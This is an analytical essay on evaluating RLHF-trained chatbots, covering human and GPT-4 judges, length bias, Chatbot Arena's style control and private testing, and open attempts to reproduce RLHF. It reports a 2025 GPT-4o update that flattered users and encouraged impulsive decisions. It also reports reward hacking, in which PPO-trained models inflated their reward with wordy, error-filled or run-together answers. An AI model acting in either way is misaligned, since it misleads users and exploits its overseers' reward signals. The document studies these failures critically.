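At each stage from the first RLHF version to the fifth, Meta compared many variants using its latest reward models and reserved human evaluation for the major versions. Open groups that tuned their models against a GPT-4 judge did much the same, but usually skipped the human evaluation.

To check its reward models, the team had three annotators rate a set of test answers from 1 to 7, and the reward models' scores rose with the ratings. The team also scored its chat models with a reward model trained on public preference data, in case Llama 2-Chat had learned to exploit the team's own, and the two sets of scores did not diverge. This second check has the same limitation as Anthropic's. The labels in WebGPT and Stack, two of the best-known public datasets, favor longer answers, so that reward model could well have shared a length bias with the team's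 own.

The final human evaluation compared the largest Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT on 4,173 prompts. For each prompt, three annotators saw the answers in random order and rated them on a seven-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Llama 2-Chat won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost the rest. If a tie counts as half a win, its win rate was about 52%.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate of Meta's model against ChatGPT was over 60%. Meta's human evaluation suggested that the two models were about level. The evaluations used different prompts, so the judge may not explain the whole difference, but a group that had only the GPT-4 figure would have concluded that Meta's model was clearly better.

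Meta also measured how well GPT-4 could predict the choices Meta's annotators made between two versions of Llama 2-Chat. On helpfulness, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators 58.6% of the time, and Meta's own reward model agreed with them 63.2% of the time. The reward model's agreement was 80.7% when annotators considered one answer significantly better and 54.7% when they saw almost no difference. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 also agreed with people less often when the two models were evenly matched.

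Meta's researchers listed several weaknesses in their human evaluation. Their prompts covered far fewer uses than occur in the real world and included none on coding or reasoning. Annotators judged only the last answer in a conversation. The researchers also warned that other prompts or instructions could change the results.

An unfair setup can skew an evaluation even when humans rate the answers. In Llama 2's main human evaluation, ChatGPT received the same opening instructions as Llama 2-Chat, which asked for safe, respectful and honest answers. Removing these instructions from ChatGPT raised Llama 2-Chat's win rate from 36% to 44%, a change of about ten times the standard error for this many prompts. AlpacaFarm had a similar problem when it told ChatGPT to keep its answers short.

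Meta's annotators also agreed least in close contests, where agreement mattered most. Gwet's AC2 was near 0.37 for these contests, including the one with ChatGPT, and near 0.55 when one model was clearly better.

### What the labs published

The labs published a good deal despite their reputation for secrecy. OpenAI released its 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries and the ratings from its evaluations. Anthropic released its helpfulness data, which became a standard training set for open groups. Meta released the Llama 2 models. All the papers describe their methods at length, and OpenAI published much of the guidance it gave its labelers.

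The labs kept the material closest to their products private. The InstructGPT paper's examples include no real customer prompts, only imitations written by the researchers. Meta published only summary statistics for its 1.4 million comparisons. An open group would have had to spend about $355,000 to collect that many, even at the 25 cents per comparison that AlpacaFarm paid. Meta's annotators also had to write the prompts, which would have added to the cost.

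Some of the method was also hard to write down. OpenAI's guide for comparing summaries lists six qualities in rough order of importance, including accuracy and conciseness. It says there are no firm rules for trading one against another, and that this is something "you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website". An open group could copy the guide, but to get the same labels it would also have needed researchers with time to give that feedback for months, and labelers who stayed long enough to learn from it.

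### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Two years after Llama 2, OpenAI had far more human feedback than any of these studies but still released a worse model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too much on short-term user feedback.

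OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed model updates at the time. Researchers first ran the model on test sets for subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. Experts inside the company then talked to it in what they called "vibe checks". After safety tests, a small share of users tried the new model, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it.

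The update did well on the test sets, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the experts felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had specifically tested for flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user feedback than to the experts' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

Part of the cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since users sometimes favor answers that agree with them. Several changes had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

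This episode concerns flattery, not length, but it is a reason not to treat human preferences as conclusive. The people who tried the update were users asking their own questions, which is closer to actual use than anything in the 2022 and 2023 evaluations, yet they preferred a model that OpenAI decided was bad for them. A model that padded its answers to look thorough could pass the same tests, particularly if users rated each answer before finding out whether it had helped.

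OpenAI's list of review steps doesn't include having a panel of trained raters compare answers to unseen prompts, which had been the main evaluation for InstructGPT. The test sets may still have included some human ratings. After the withdrawal, the company said it would add tests for flattery and give more weight to experts' hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over behavior problems even when user comparisons looked good.

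## Public votes and the human taste for length

Open groups could not afford to keep paying trained labelers by the hour, but from April 2023 they could use public votes for free. That month LMSYS, the team behind Vicuna and MT-Bench, opened Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can put a question to two chatbots. The visitor reads both answers side by side and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway the voter.

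By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on more than 50 models (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Anthropic's 2022 assistant relied on about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, unlike InstructGPT's labelers.

### From votes to ratings

LMSYS first published Elo ratings, then switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together. The site shows closely matched pairs more often because their order is harder to settle. To correct for this, the calculation gives less weight to each vote on a frequently shown pair. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share a rank.

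A new model needs time to collect enough votes for a rating. In July 2023 LMSYS was using GPT-4's MT-Bench scores alongside Arena ratings to evaluate all new models. It also released 33,000 Arena conversations with their votes. Arena votes became the usual standard for checking automatic judges, and AlpacaEval's developers justified their length correction partly by showing that it raised the benchmark's correlation with the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

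The Arena was less useful for measuring what RLHF had added. It ranks finished chatbots, so a group would have needed to enter both its RLHF model and its SFT model and wait for enough votes on each.

### Voters and fact-checkers

Chiang and colleagues tested the votes by having graduate students re-judge 160 battles from each of two pairings. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and they checked facts with a search engine, taking three to five minutes per battle. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's win rate according to each kind of judge.

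| Judge | Against Llama 2 13B (%) | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena voters | 81.2 | 76.3 |
| First expert | 89.4 | 82.5 |
| Second expert | 86.9 | 89.4 |
| GPT-4 | 78.8 | 79.4 |

Voters agreed with the experts on 73% to 83% of battles, and the experts agreed with each other on 79% and 90%. Chiang and colleagues considered the votes to be of decent quality. They attributed most of the gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

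The experts preferred the stronger model 6 to 13 points more often than the voters did. Voters who miss errors therefore make a weak model look closer to a strong one, which helps small open models. With GPT-4 as the judge, win rates were within about three points of the voters'. On individual battles, though, GPT-4 agreed slightly more often with the experts (76% to 81%) than with the voters (75.6%), so it wasn't simply reproducing the voters' mistakes.

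### Style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) analyzes how much length and formatting affected the votes. It opens with two questions: why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected.

The method, called style control, adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

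Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, z lists the differences between their answers in four style features, and γ holds one coefficient for each difference. The features are length in tokens and the numbers of markdown headers, bold phrases and lists. LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' combined total for that feature.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
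|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest effect. When the regression left it out, the apparent effect of lists more than tripled, because answers with lists tend to be longer. LMSYS normalized the features so that their coefficients could be compared. If a unit is one standard deviation, as seems likely, then between two equally strong models, the answer that is one unit longer would win about 56% of the time. That is an advantage of about 43 Elo points, which is modest in one battle but enough to move a model several places in a crowded ranking.

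The next table gives some of the changes in rank.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2 mini, a small model from xAI, fell twelve places. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change, and on difficult prompts it rose only from fourth to third. The top model stayed first in every version of the ranking, so style did not fully determine the rankings.

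Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus two places, while controlling for formatting alone moved it eight. How far a model moves depends on both the size of the coefficient and how unusual the model's answers are, and Claude 3 Opus presumably used much less markdown than its rivals.

LMSYS cautioned that the analysis was observational. It gave the example of a reasoning question where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. The regression would count some of that improvement as style. LMSYS hoped to address this with randomized trials. AlpacaEval's correction has the same weakness.

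*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the idea by adding emoji and emotional tone to the features. Scale AI also included a style control in its rival ranking based on users' preferences, as described in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

### The Llama 4 entry

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". The score put that version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the software developer Simon Willison at first took this for the released model's score, then corrected himself.

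LMArena's operators called Meta's Llama 4 entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April. They also published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the entry's answers as consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version was more concise, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

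AiNews reported that when the operators tested the released version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Meta said it had optimized the experimental version "for conversationality". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules at the time did not specifically forbid customized versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

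The two versions presumably shared most of their training, so the difference in rank is good evidence that tuning for voters' taste can raise a model's rank substantially. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, since the experimental version also differed in tone and formatting, and perhaps in ways that made its answers better.

### Private testing

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena favored a few large companies. They analyzed about two million battles involving 243 models. They found 27 anonymous models from Meta and ten from Google that were tested between January and March 2025, but none from academic labs. Meta's total was 43 including the site's image-understanding leaderboard. A company could test many versions in private and publish only the score of the one it released.

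When a company keeps only the highest-scoring of several versions, its score is inflated even if the versions are identical, because every score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues entered two copies of one model, Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. With the same margin of error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

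Their simulations produced larger effects, but the paper is inconsistent about the size. It gives about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place and about 50 points from testing twenty in another.

The site's operators, who have since left LMSYS to form a company now called Arena, disputed much of this. They said the 100-point figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. They estimated that 50 private tests would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. They added that any provider could test several versions and that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped.

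Arena is right that the two copies' scores are statistically indistinguishable and that any advantage from luck fades with new votes. But a company choosing among different versions also finds the one voters like best, and that advantage lasts. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies identify their best models. If voters overvalue length, though, the same process will tend to select wordier versions.

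Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI's and Google's models had received 20.4% and 19.2% of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. They then fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses an automatic judge. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much human voters would have liked the new model.

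Most of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that the site showed its models too rarely. They disclosed this. The connection is a reason to treat their interpretation with care, but both sides accept that private testing took place.

### The rules in 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, closes the loophole that Meta used. A company that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Companies can still test several versions anonymously and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of versions. Arena instead marks a score as "preliminary" until enough votes have arrived after release, which addresses lucky scores but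 doesn't stop companies from choosing the version that best suits voters' taste.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, limits the leaderboard to "first-party foundation models". That seems to exclude models that one group fine-tunes from another's, including Vicuna and most of the models open groups made in 2023.

Arena now publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control, which appears to be the default for text. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it also began correcting for two other biases in a new kind of vote, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model answered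 earlier in the conversation.

### Whether a taste for length is a mistake

If voters favor long answers, anyone who chooses judges by their agreement with votes will tend to pick judges that favor long answers too.

Checking a length correction against votes has a similar problem. Suppose length alone earns a model 100 extra Elo points from an automatic judge and 40 from voters. A correction that removes all 100 points will be more accurate than one that removes 60, but the one that removes 60 will match the votes exactly.

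Evaluators could compare the judge with style-controlled votes instead. But style control and AlpacaEval's correction both treat the remaining link between length and winning as bias, so they could agree and both be wrong. Tests with fixed answers avoid this problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* used this kind of check and found that the automatic judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

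The opposing view is that people are entitled to like longer answers. An explanation can help someone who didn't know enough to ask for it, and headings make an answer easier to scan. Many prompts have no correct answer, and for those little seems to matter more than the preference of the person who asked. Arena's operators defended private testing on these grounds, writing that if it helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing", The Decoder reported.

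This argument is strongest for requests such as travel plans or poems, where readers can see whether an answer suits them. It is much weaker for factual questions, because voters who prefer a detailed answer usually assume that the details are true. If checking the facts would change their preference, that preference is a mistake by their own standards. Chiang and colleagues' experts reached different verdicts from the voters after looking things up, and crowdworkers in Wu and Aji's study rated long answers with several major errors above short correct ones.

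Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. Such voters can skip an extra 300 words that someone who needs the answer at work would have to read. People vote before using the answer, so their votes can't reflect that extra reading time. In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents that also uses people's behavior, such as whether they download the finished file or ask the model to try again. Similar records for ordinary chat would help to show whether people who vote for longer answers get more use out of them.

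## The reproduction attempts re-examined

When a group says that it has reproduced RLHF, it may mean any of four things:

- The reward rose during training.
- Judges or people prefer the trained model's answers to the SFT model's.
- The improvement holds up when answers are equally long, and on tests with right answers.
- The improvement is as large as the labs reported.

PPO optimizes the reward directly, so a rising reward shows little more than that the code works. Few open groups in 2023 checked whether their gains held when the compared responses were the same length. The benchmark for the size of the gain was InstructGPT's 73% win rate over its SFT model. Four well-documented attempts between July 2023 and March 2024 did well on some of these measures and badly on others.

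### Secrets of RLHF

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), Zheng, Dou and colleagues from Fudan University and ByteDance tried to make PPO stable enough for other groups to use. They trained 7-billion-parameter models in English and Chinese. They trained the English reward model on 160,000 of Anthropic's public comparisons and the Chinese one on 39,000 pairs labeled by hired annotators.

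With ordinary PPO, the reward rose steadily, but neither people nor GPT-4 thought the answers were getting better. The model had learned patterns that the reward model overrated, and its answers had become uniformly longer. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommended monitoring answer length and the KL divergence from the SFT model, which were better signs of trouble than the reward. Their PPO-max, which limits extreme rewards and relies on a KL penalty, stayed stable for 10,000 steps.

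Annotators then compared the PPO-max models with the SFT models on new prompts. On English helpfulness prompts, they preferred the RLHF model 44% of the time and the SFT model 30%, with ties making up the rest. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 62% and 5%. GPT-4's ratings were broadly similar but showed a larger gain in helpfulness.

This is better evidence than most open groups had in 2023, because it comes from human raters and unseen prompts. Length probably doesn't explain the harmlessness result, since a short refusal is often the best answer to a harmful request. It could explain some of the much smaller lead in helpfulness, because the team didn't adjust for it.

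The team did notice that its Chinese reward model overrated long answers. In the test pairs where the model's scores differed most from human judgments, it had scored the longer answer higher, and that answer often contained invented facts. For a prompt about who the gymnast Zou Kai is, the better answer gives his correct birth date and birthplace in one sentence. The reward model scored a longer answer much higher, though that answer gives the wrong birth year and province and places him at the 2000 Olympics, when he was 12.

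PPO also lowered the Chinese model's score on C-Eval, an exam with about 13,000 multiple-choice questions. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into PPO training reduced the drop.

The paper's introduction overstates the evidence when it describes the models as comparable to ChatGPT in alignment. The team compared them with ChatGPT only on harmlessness, with GPT-4 as the judge. RLHF cut the English model's losses to ChatGPT from 45% of prompts to 24% and the Chinese model's from 37% to 29%, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that both models still lagged behind.

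### Zephyr

DPO avoids most of PPO's stability problems. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (*Zephyr*, 2023) used DPO to train a chatbot from Mistral 7B in a few hours on 16 GPUs.

Zephyr's training used no human labels. For the supervised stage, the team at Hugging Face used about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The preference data came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had rated four models' answers to each of 64,000 prompts. The team paired the top-rated answer with one of the other three at random. GPT-4 then judged the finished model, so any bias it had could shape Zephyr's training and then raise its scores, as the panel's could in AlpacaFarm.

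The table shows scores after different kinds of training. AlpacaEval win rates are against Davinci003, with standard errors of 1.0 to 1.2 points.

| Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the preferred answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |
| SFT, then three passes of DPO (released model) | 7.34 | 90.6 |

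Tunstall and colleagues wrote that DPO greatly increased scores on both benchmarks. That is fair for MT-Bench, but one pass of DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. The five-point gain after three passes is more convincing.

The Zephyr paper doesn't report answer lengths. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, found that Zephyr's answers on AlpacaEval averaged 2,721 characters, nearly twice the 1,416 of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Neither paper gives a length for Zephyr's SFT model, so we can't tell how much of the extra length came from DPO. Tunstall and colleagues named the judge as their main limitation, because GPT-4 favors models trained on its output and long answers that may be wrong.

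One of their examples shows how a longer answer can be both better and worse. A startup invests $8,000 in its first year and half as much in its second. The SFT model gave a two-year total of $16,000, while the DPO model worked through the sum and correctly got $12,000. When asked what the startup would invest in the third year if it halved the amount again, the DPO model correctly answered $2,000, but added, without being asked, a three-year total of $12,000, which should have been $14,000.

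Zephyr did worse in human votes on Chatbot Arena than in GPT-4's judgments. AlpacaEval put it about level with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but in the December 2023 Arena ratings from Chiang and colleagues, Zephyr had 1045 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo 1112, so Zephyr should win about 40% of their battles. MT-Bench had placed Zephyr above Llama 2-Chat 70B, but Arena voters rated it 24 points lower. With that gap, Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained without human labels, would still be expected to win about 47% of its battles with a model ten times its size.

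### Tülu 2 with DPO

Ivison and colleagues applied Zephyr's DPO recipe to Llama 2 models of three sizes, starting from their own SFT models. They reported answer lengths alongside the scores, which makes their results much easier to interpret. Each cell in the table below gives the values before and after DPO.

| Size | AlpacaEval (%) | MT-Bench | Average length (characters) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
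| 7B | 73.9 → 85.1 | 6.30 → 6.27 | 1,248 → 1,437 | 50.4 → 50.7 |
| 13B | 78.9 → 89.5 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 1,034 → 1,414 | 55.4 → 55.3 |
| 70B | 86.6 → 95.1 | 7.49 → 7.89 | 1,011 → 1,414 | 67.3 → 67.8 |

DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8 to 11 points at every model size and barely changed scores on MMLU, school mathematics and coding. The clearest loss was on TydiQA, a test of questions about a given passage in several languages, where the 70B model's score fell from 53.6 to 35.8. Ivison and colleagues blamed the drop on the mostly English training data. Wordiness may have contributed, because the test's F1 score measures overlap with a reference answer and falls when a response has extra words.

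They noted that DPO had made their models wordier, as earlier work would predict, but that the models were still much less wordy than other open models. They left the explanation to future work.

AlpacaEval did not then require a particular version of GPT-4, so Ivison and colleagues used the same version throughout. In their run, Zephyr scored 86.3% instead of 90.6%, a difference almost as large as its apparent gain from DPO. They also found that UltraFeedback contains prompts from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, so they left TruthfulQA out of their comparisons. Zephyr was also trained on UltraFeedback, so its published TruthfulQA score, the best of any 7B model in its paper, may be too high.

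The Arena ratings support the view that Tülu 2 was a good chatbot, though not as good as AlpacaEval suggested. AlpacaEval ranked the 70B model above both GPT-3.5 Turbo and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Its Arena rating was 1105, roughly level with GPT-3.5 Turbo's 1112 and clearly behind GPT-4's 1153. It was 36 points ahead of Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had built from the same base model with over a million human comparisons.

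### OpenAI's summarization result, rebuilt

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) gave three reasons why open groups had struggled to reproduce the labs' chatbots: small coding choices can ruin PPO, chatbot answers are hard to evaluate, and each experiment takes a long time. They therefore went back to the 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues. That study's answers were short summaries, and OpenAI had released its labels.

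"The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO" reports results for models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each trained with four random seeds. Larger models did better, as they had at OpenAI. GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. OpenAI's labelers had preferred summaries from a similar-sized model about 70% of the time.

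GPT-3.5 is a poor judge of length, and the PPO summaries were generally longer than the SFT model's, so Huang and colleagues compared summaries at the same length relative to the human-written ones. The PPO models won more often than the SFT models at every length. Longer summaries also won more often, but the researchers could not tell whether GPT-3.5 was biased toward them or they were better.

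Two of the 1B runs got a higher reward than the others, even after the KL penalty, so they would have been chosen as the best 1B models on reward alone. But GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The models had started running words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

Several of the paper's 25 details affect length directly. Programmers often use one token both to mark the end of an answer and to pad short examples to a common length. Training ignores padding, so it ignores the end marker too, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues used separate tokens and gave a reward of −1 to any summary that didn't end properly. They had to infer the reward rule from OpenAI's code and an earlier paper.

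### How the attempts compare

Neither DPO team had a judge compare its model directly with the SFT model, but the Bradley–Terry formula can estimate win rates comparable to InstructGPT's 73%. In Hu and colleagues' tests against GPT-4 Turbo, the 70B Tülu 2 model won 7.3% of comparisons before DPO and 15.7% after. The odds of winning rose from 0.079 to 0.186, a ratio of 2.35, so the DPO model should beat the SFT model about 70% of the time. The estimates for the smaller models are 71% and 73%. With reference answers of similar length, all three estimates fall to between 62% and 64%. These figures are rough, partly because models with different answer lengths were compared with different references.

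Zephyr's scores against Davinci003 imply a 62% win rate, and the crowdworkers' scores for AlpacaFarm's PPO model imply 61%. For *Secrets of RLHF*, counting ties as half a win gives 57% on helpfulness and about 78% on harmlessness.

| | Secrets of RLHF | Zephyr | Tülu 2 with DPO | N+ Implementation Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Annotators and GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| Answer length | Grew as ordinary PPO failed | 2,721 characters, SFT length unknown | 15% to 40% longer than SFT | Generally longer than SFT |
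| Arena rating, December 2023 | – | 1045 | 1105 (70B) | – |
| Did the reward rise? | Yes, even when answers got no better | No separate reward model | No separate reward model | Yes, even when summaries got worse |
| Did judges prefer it to SFT? | Yes, people and GPT-4 | Yes, after three passes | Yes on AlpacaEval, mixed on MT-Bench | Yes |
| Did the gain hold at equal length? | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, but smaller | Yes |
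| Did it hold on tests with right answers? | C-Eval score fell | No comparison with SFT | Mostly unchanged, TydiQA fell | Not tested |
| Was it as large as the labs'? | Not on helpfulness | Probably not | Close, but smaller at equal length | Apparently, with a weaker judge |

Among the chatbots, Tülu 2 has the strongest case for having reproduced InstructGPT's result. But its figures of 70% to 73% come from GPT-4 Turbo's judgments, while InstructGPT's 73% comes from people whom OpenAI had told to mark down rambling answers.

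### Longer answers counted as success

Nathan Lambert, who worked on both Zephyr and Tülu 2, called this problem the "chattiness paradox" in *How RLHF works, part 2*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects, in April 2024. He wrote that methods such as DPO do make chatbots better in ways that people care about, but that many groups push them too far and publish "obviously meaningless" scores. His example was papers in which a 7-billion-parameter model appears to beat GPT-4, which he considered impossible. He also named the Snorkel and Contextual AI models, which were among those that lost places when Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval for length.

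Lambert traced the chattiness to the preference data. GPT-4 chooses the preferred answers in most of the popular datasets, and it tends to favor answers written by OpenAI's models or similar to theirs. The rejected answers often come from weaker open models, which write differently. Training then makes every feature of the preferred answers more likely, including their length. He argued that the KL penalty doesn't prevent this because a model has enough parameters to change a great deal while staying within the limit on the text being measured.

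His example of a real gain is Starling Beta, which its developers made by applying PPO to another group's chatbot. It rose ten places on Chatbot Arena, and its answers also got longer, in a way he thought helped the voters. This is a practitioner's judgment, and Arena voters like long answers too, so length may explain some of the rise. His general point still fits the measurements for Tülu 2, whose gain shrank at equal length but didn't disappear.

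### Gains that win rates missed

A judge that rewards length also underrates concise models. Ivison and colleagues compared their 13B Tülu 2 DPO model with Xwin-LM 13B, another open model. Xwin scored 91.0% on AlpacaEval and Tülu 89.5%, and their MT-Bench scores were 7.01 and 7.00. But Xwin's answers averaged 2,748 characters and Tülu's 1,414. Xwin would look slightly better on the leaderboard, although its users had to read nearly twice as much for about the same result. Interconnects' *RLHF progress* reports that much of the open community already considered the less wordy of two models with equal win rates to be stronger.

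That rule of thumb doesn't measure how much a concise model loses, but Hu and colleagues' tests give some idea. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers average 363 words, far more than Tülu 2's. When the references were about as long as Tülu 2's answers, the 70B DPO model's win rate rose from 15.7% to 17.9%, and the SFT model's from 7.3% to 10.9%.

The same error can mislead a team choosing training settings. Huang and colleagues tested reward whitening, which rescales each batch of rewards to a standard spread. Whitening made the summaries shorter and lowered the win rate, so a team looking only at win rates would have rejected it. At equal lengths, models trained with and without whitening did about equally well.

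### Why open results fell short of the labs'

Weak measurement explains only part of the gap between open groups and the labs. Open groups also had less preference data of their own, smaller models and no access to many of the labs' training details.

The evidence is clearest that training details matter. Zheng and colleagues kept the data and the model fixed and changed only the PPO code, which determined whether training collapsed or stayed stable. Huang and colleagues, using OpenAI's own labels and models of similar size, reproduced its summarization result once they had worked out the details. The method is therefore reproducible, at least for short summaries. But better code doesn't correct a biased reward model. Every variant of PPO that Zheng and colleagues tried changed answer length in much the same way early in training, and they suspected the reward model was the cause.

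Model size mattered among the smallest models. With the same data and code, the 1B summarization reward model agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% for the 2.8B model and 77% for the 6.9B model. The effect is less clear in larger models, since at equal length DPO gave the 7B, 13B and 70B Tülu models nearly the same estimated advantage over their SFT models. OpenAI's 1.3B InstructGPT also worked well, so small size can't be the only obstacle.

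A shortage of preference data is harder to assess. Zheng and colleagues had 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic, more than Anthropic's own team had used for helpfulness, so quantity alone probably isn't the explanation. Quality may matter more. Their Chinese reward model was more accurate than the English one despite having far fewer pairs, but they thought this was because the responses within each Chinese pair differed more in quality and were easier to tell apart.

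The labs also collected fresh comparisons of their own models' latest answers, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that this helped. None of the four open attempts did this, so we can't tell from them how much difference it would have made. For chatbots, every comparison between an open group and a lab also mixes the effects of data, size, code and judges.

### Later open evaluations

Open groups have since made their results easier to check. *Tulu 3* (2024) released the model from each stage of training, so anyone can measure what each stage added. It also released its evaluation code and a tool for keeping test questions out of the training data. Its last stage uses reinforcement learning with a reward based on a program's check of the answer instead of on preferences, so extra words earn no reward unless the answer is right.

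*SP^2DPO* (2026), which generalizes DPO, reports both raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. It also plots the difference in length between the preferred and rejected answers in its training data, which can reveal a length bias before training begins.
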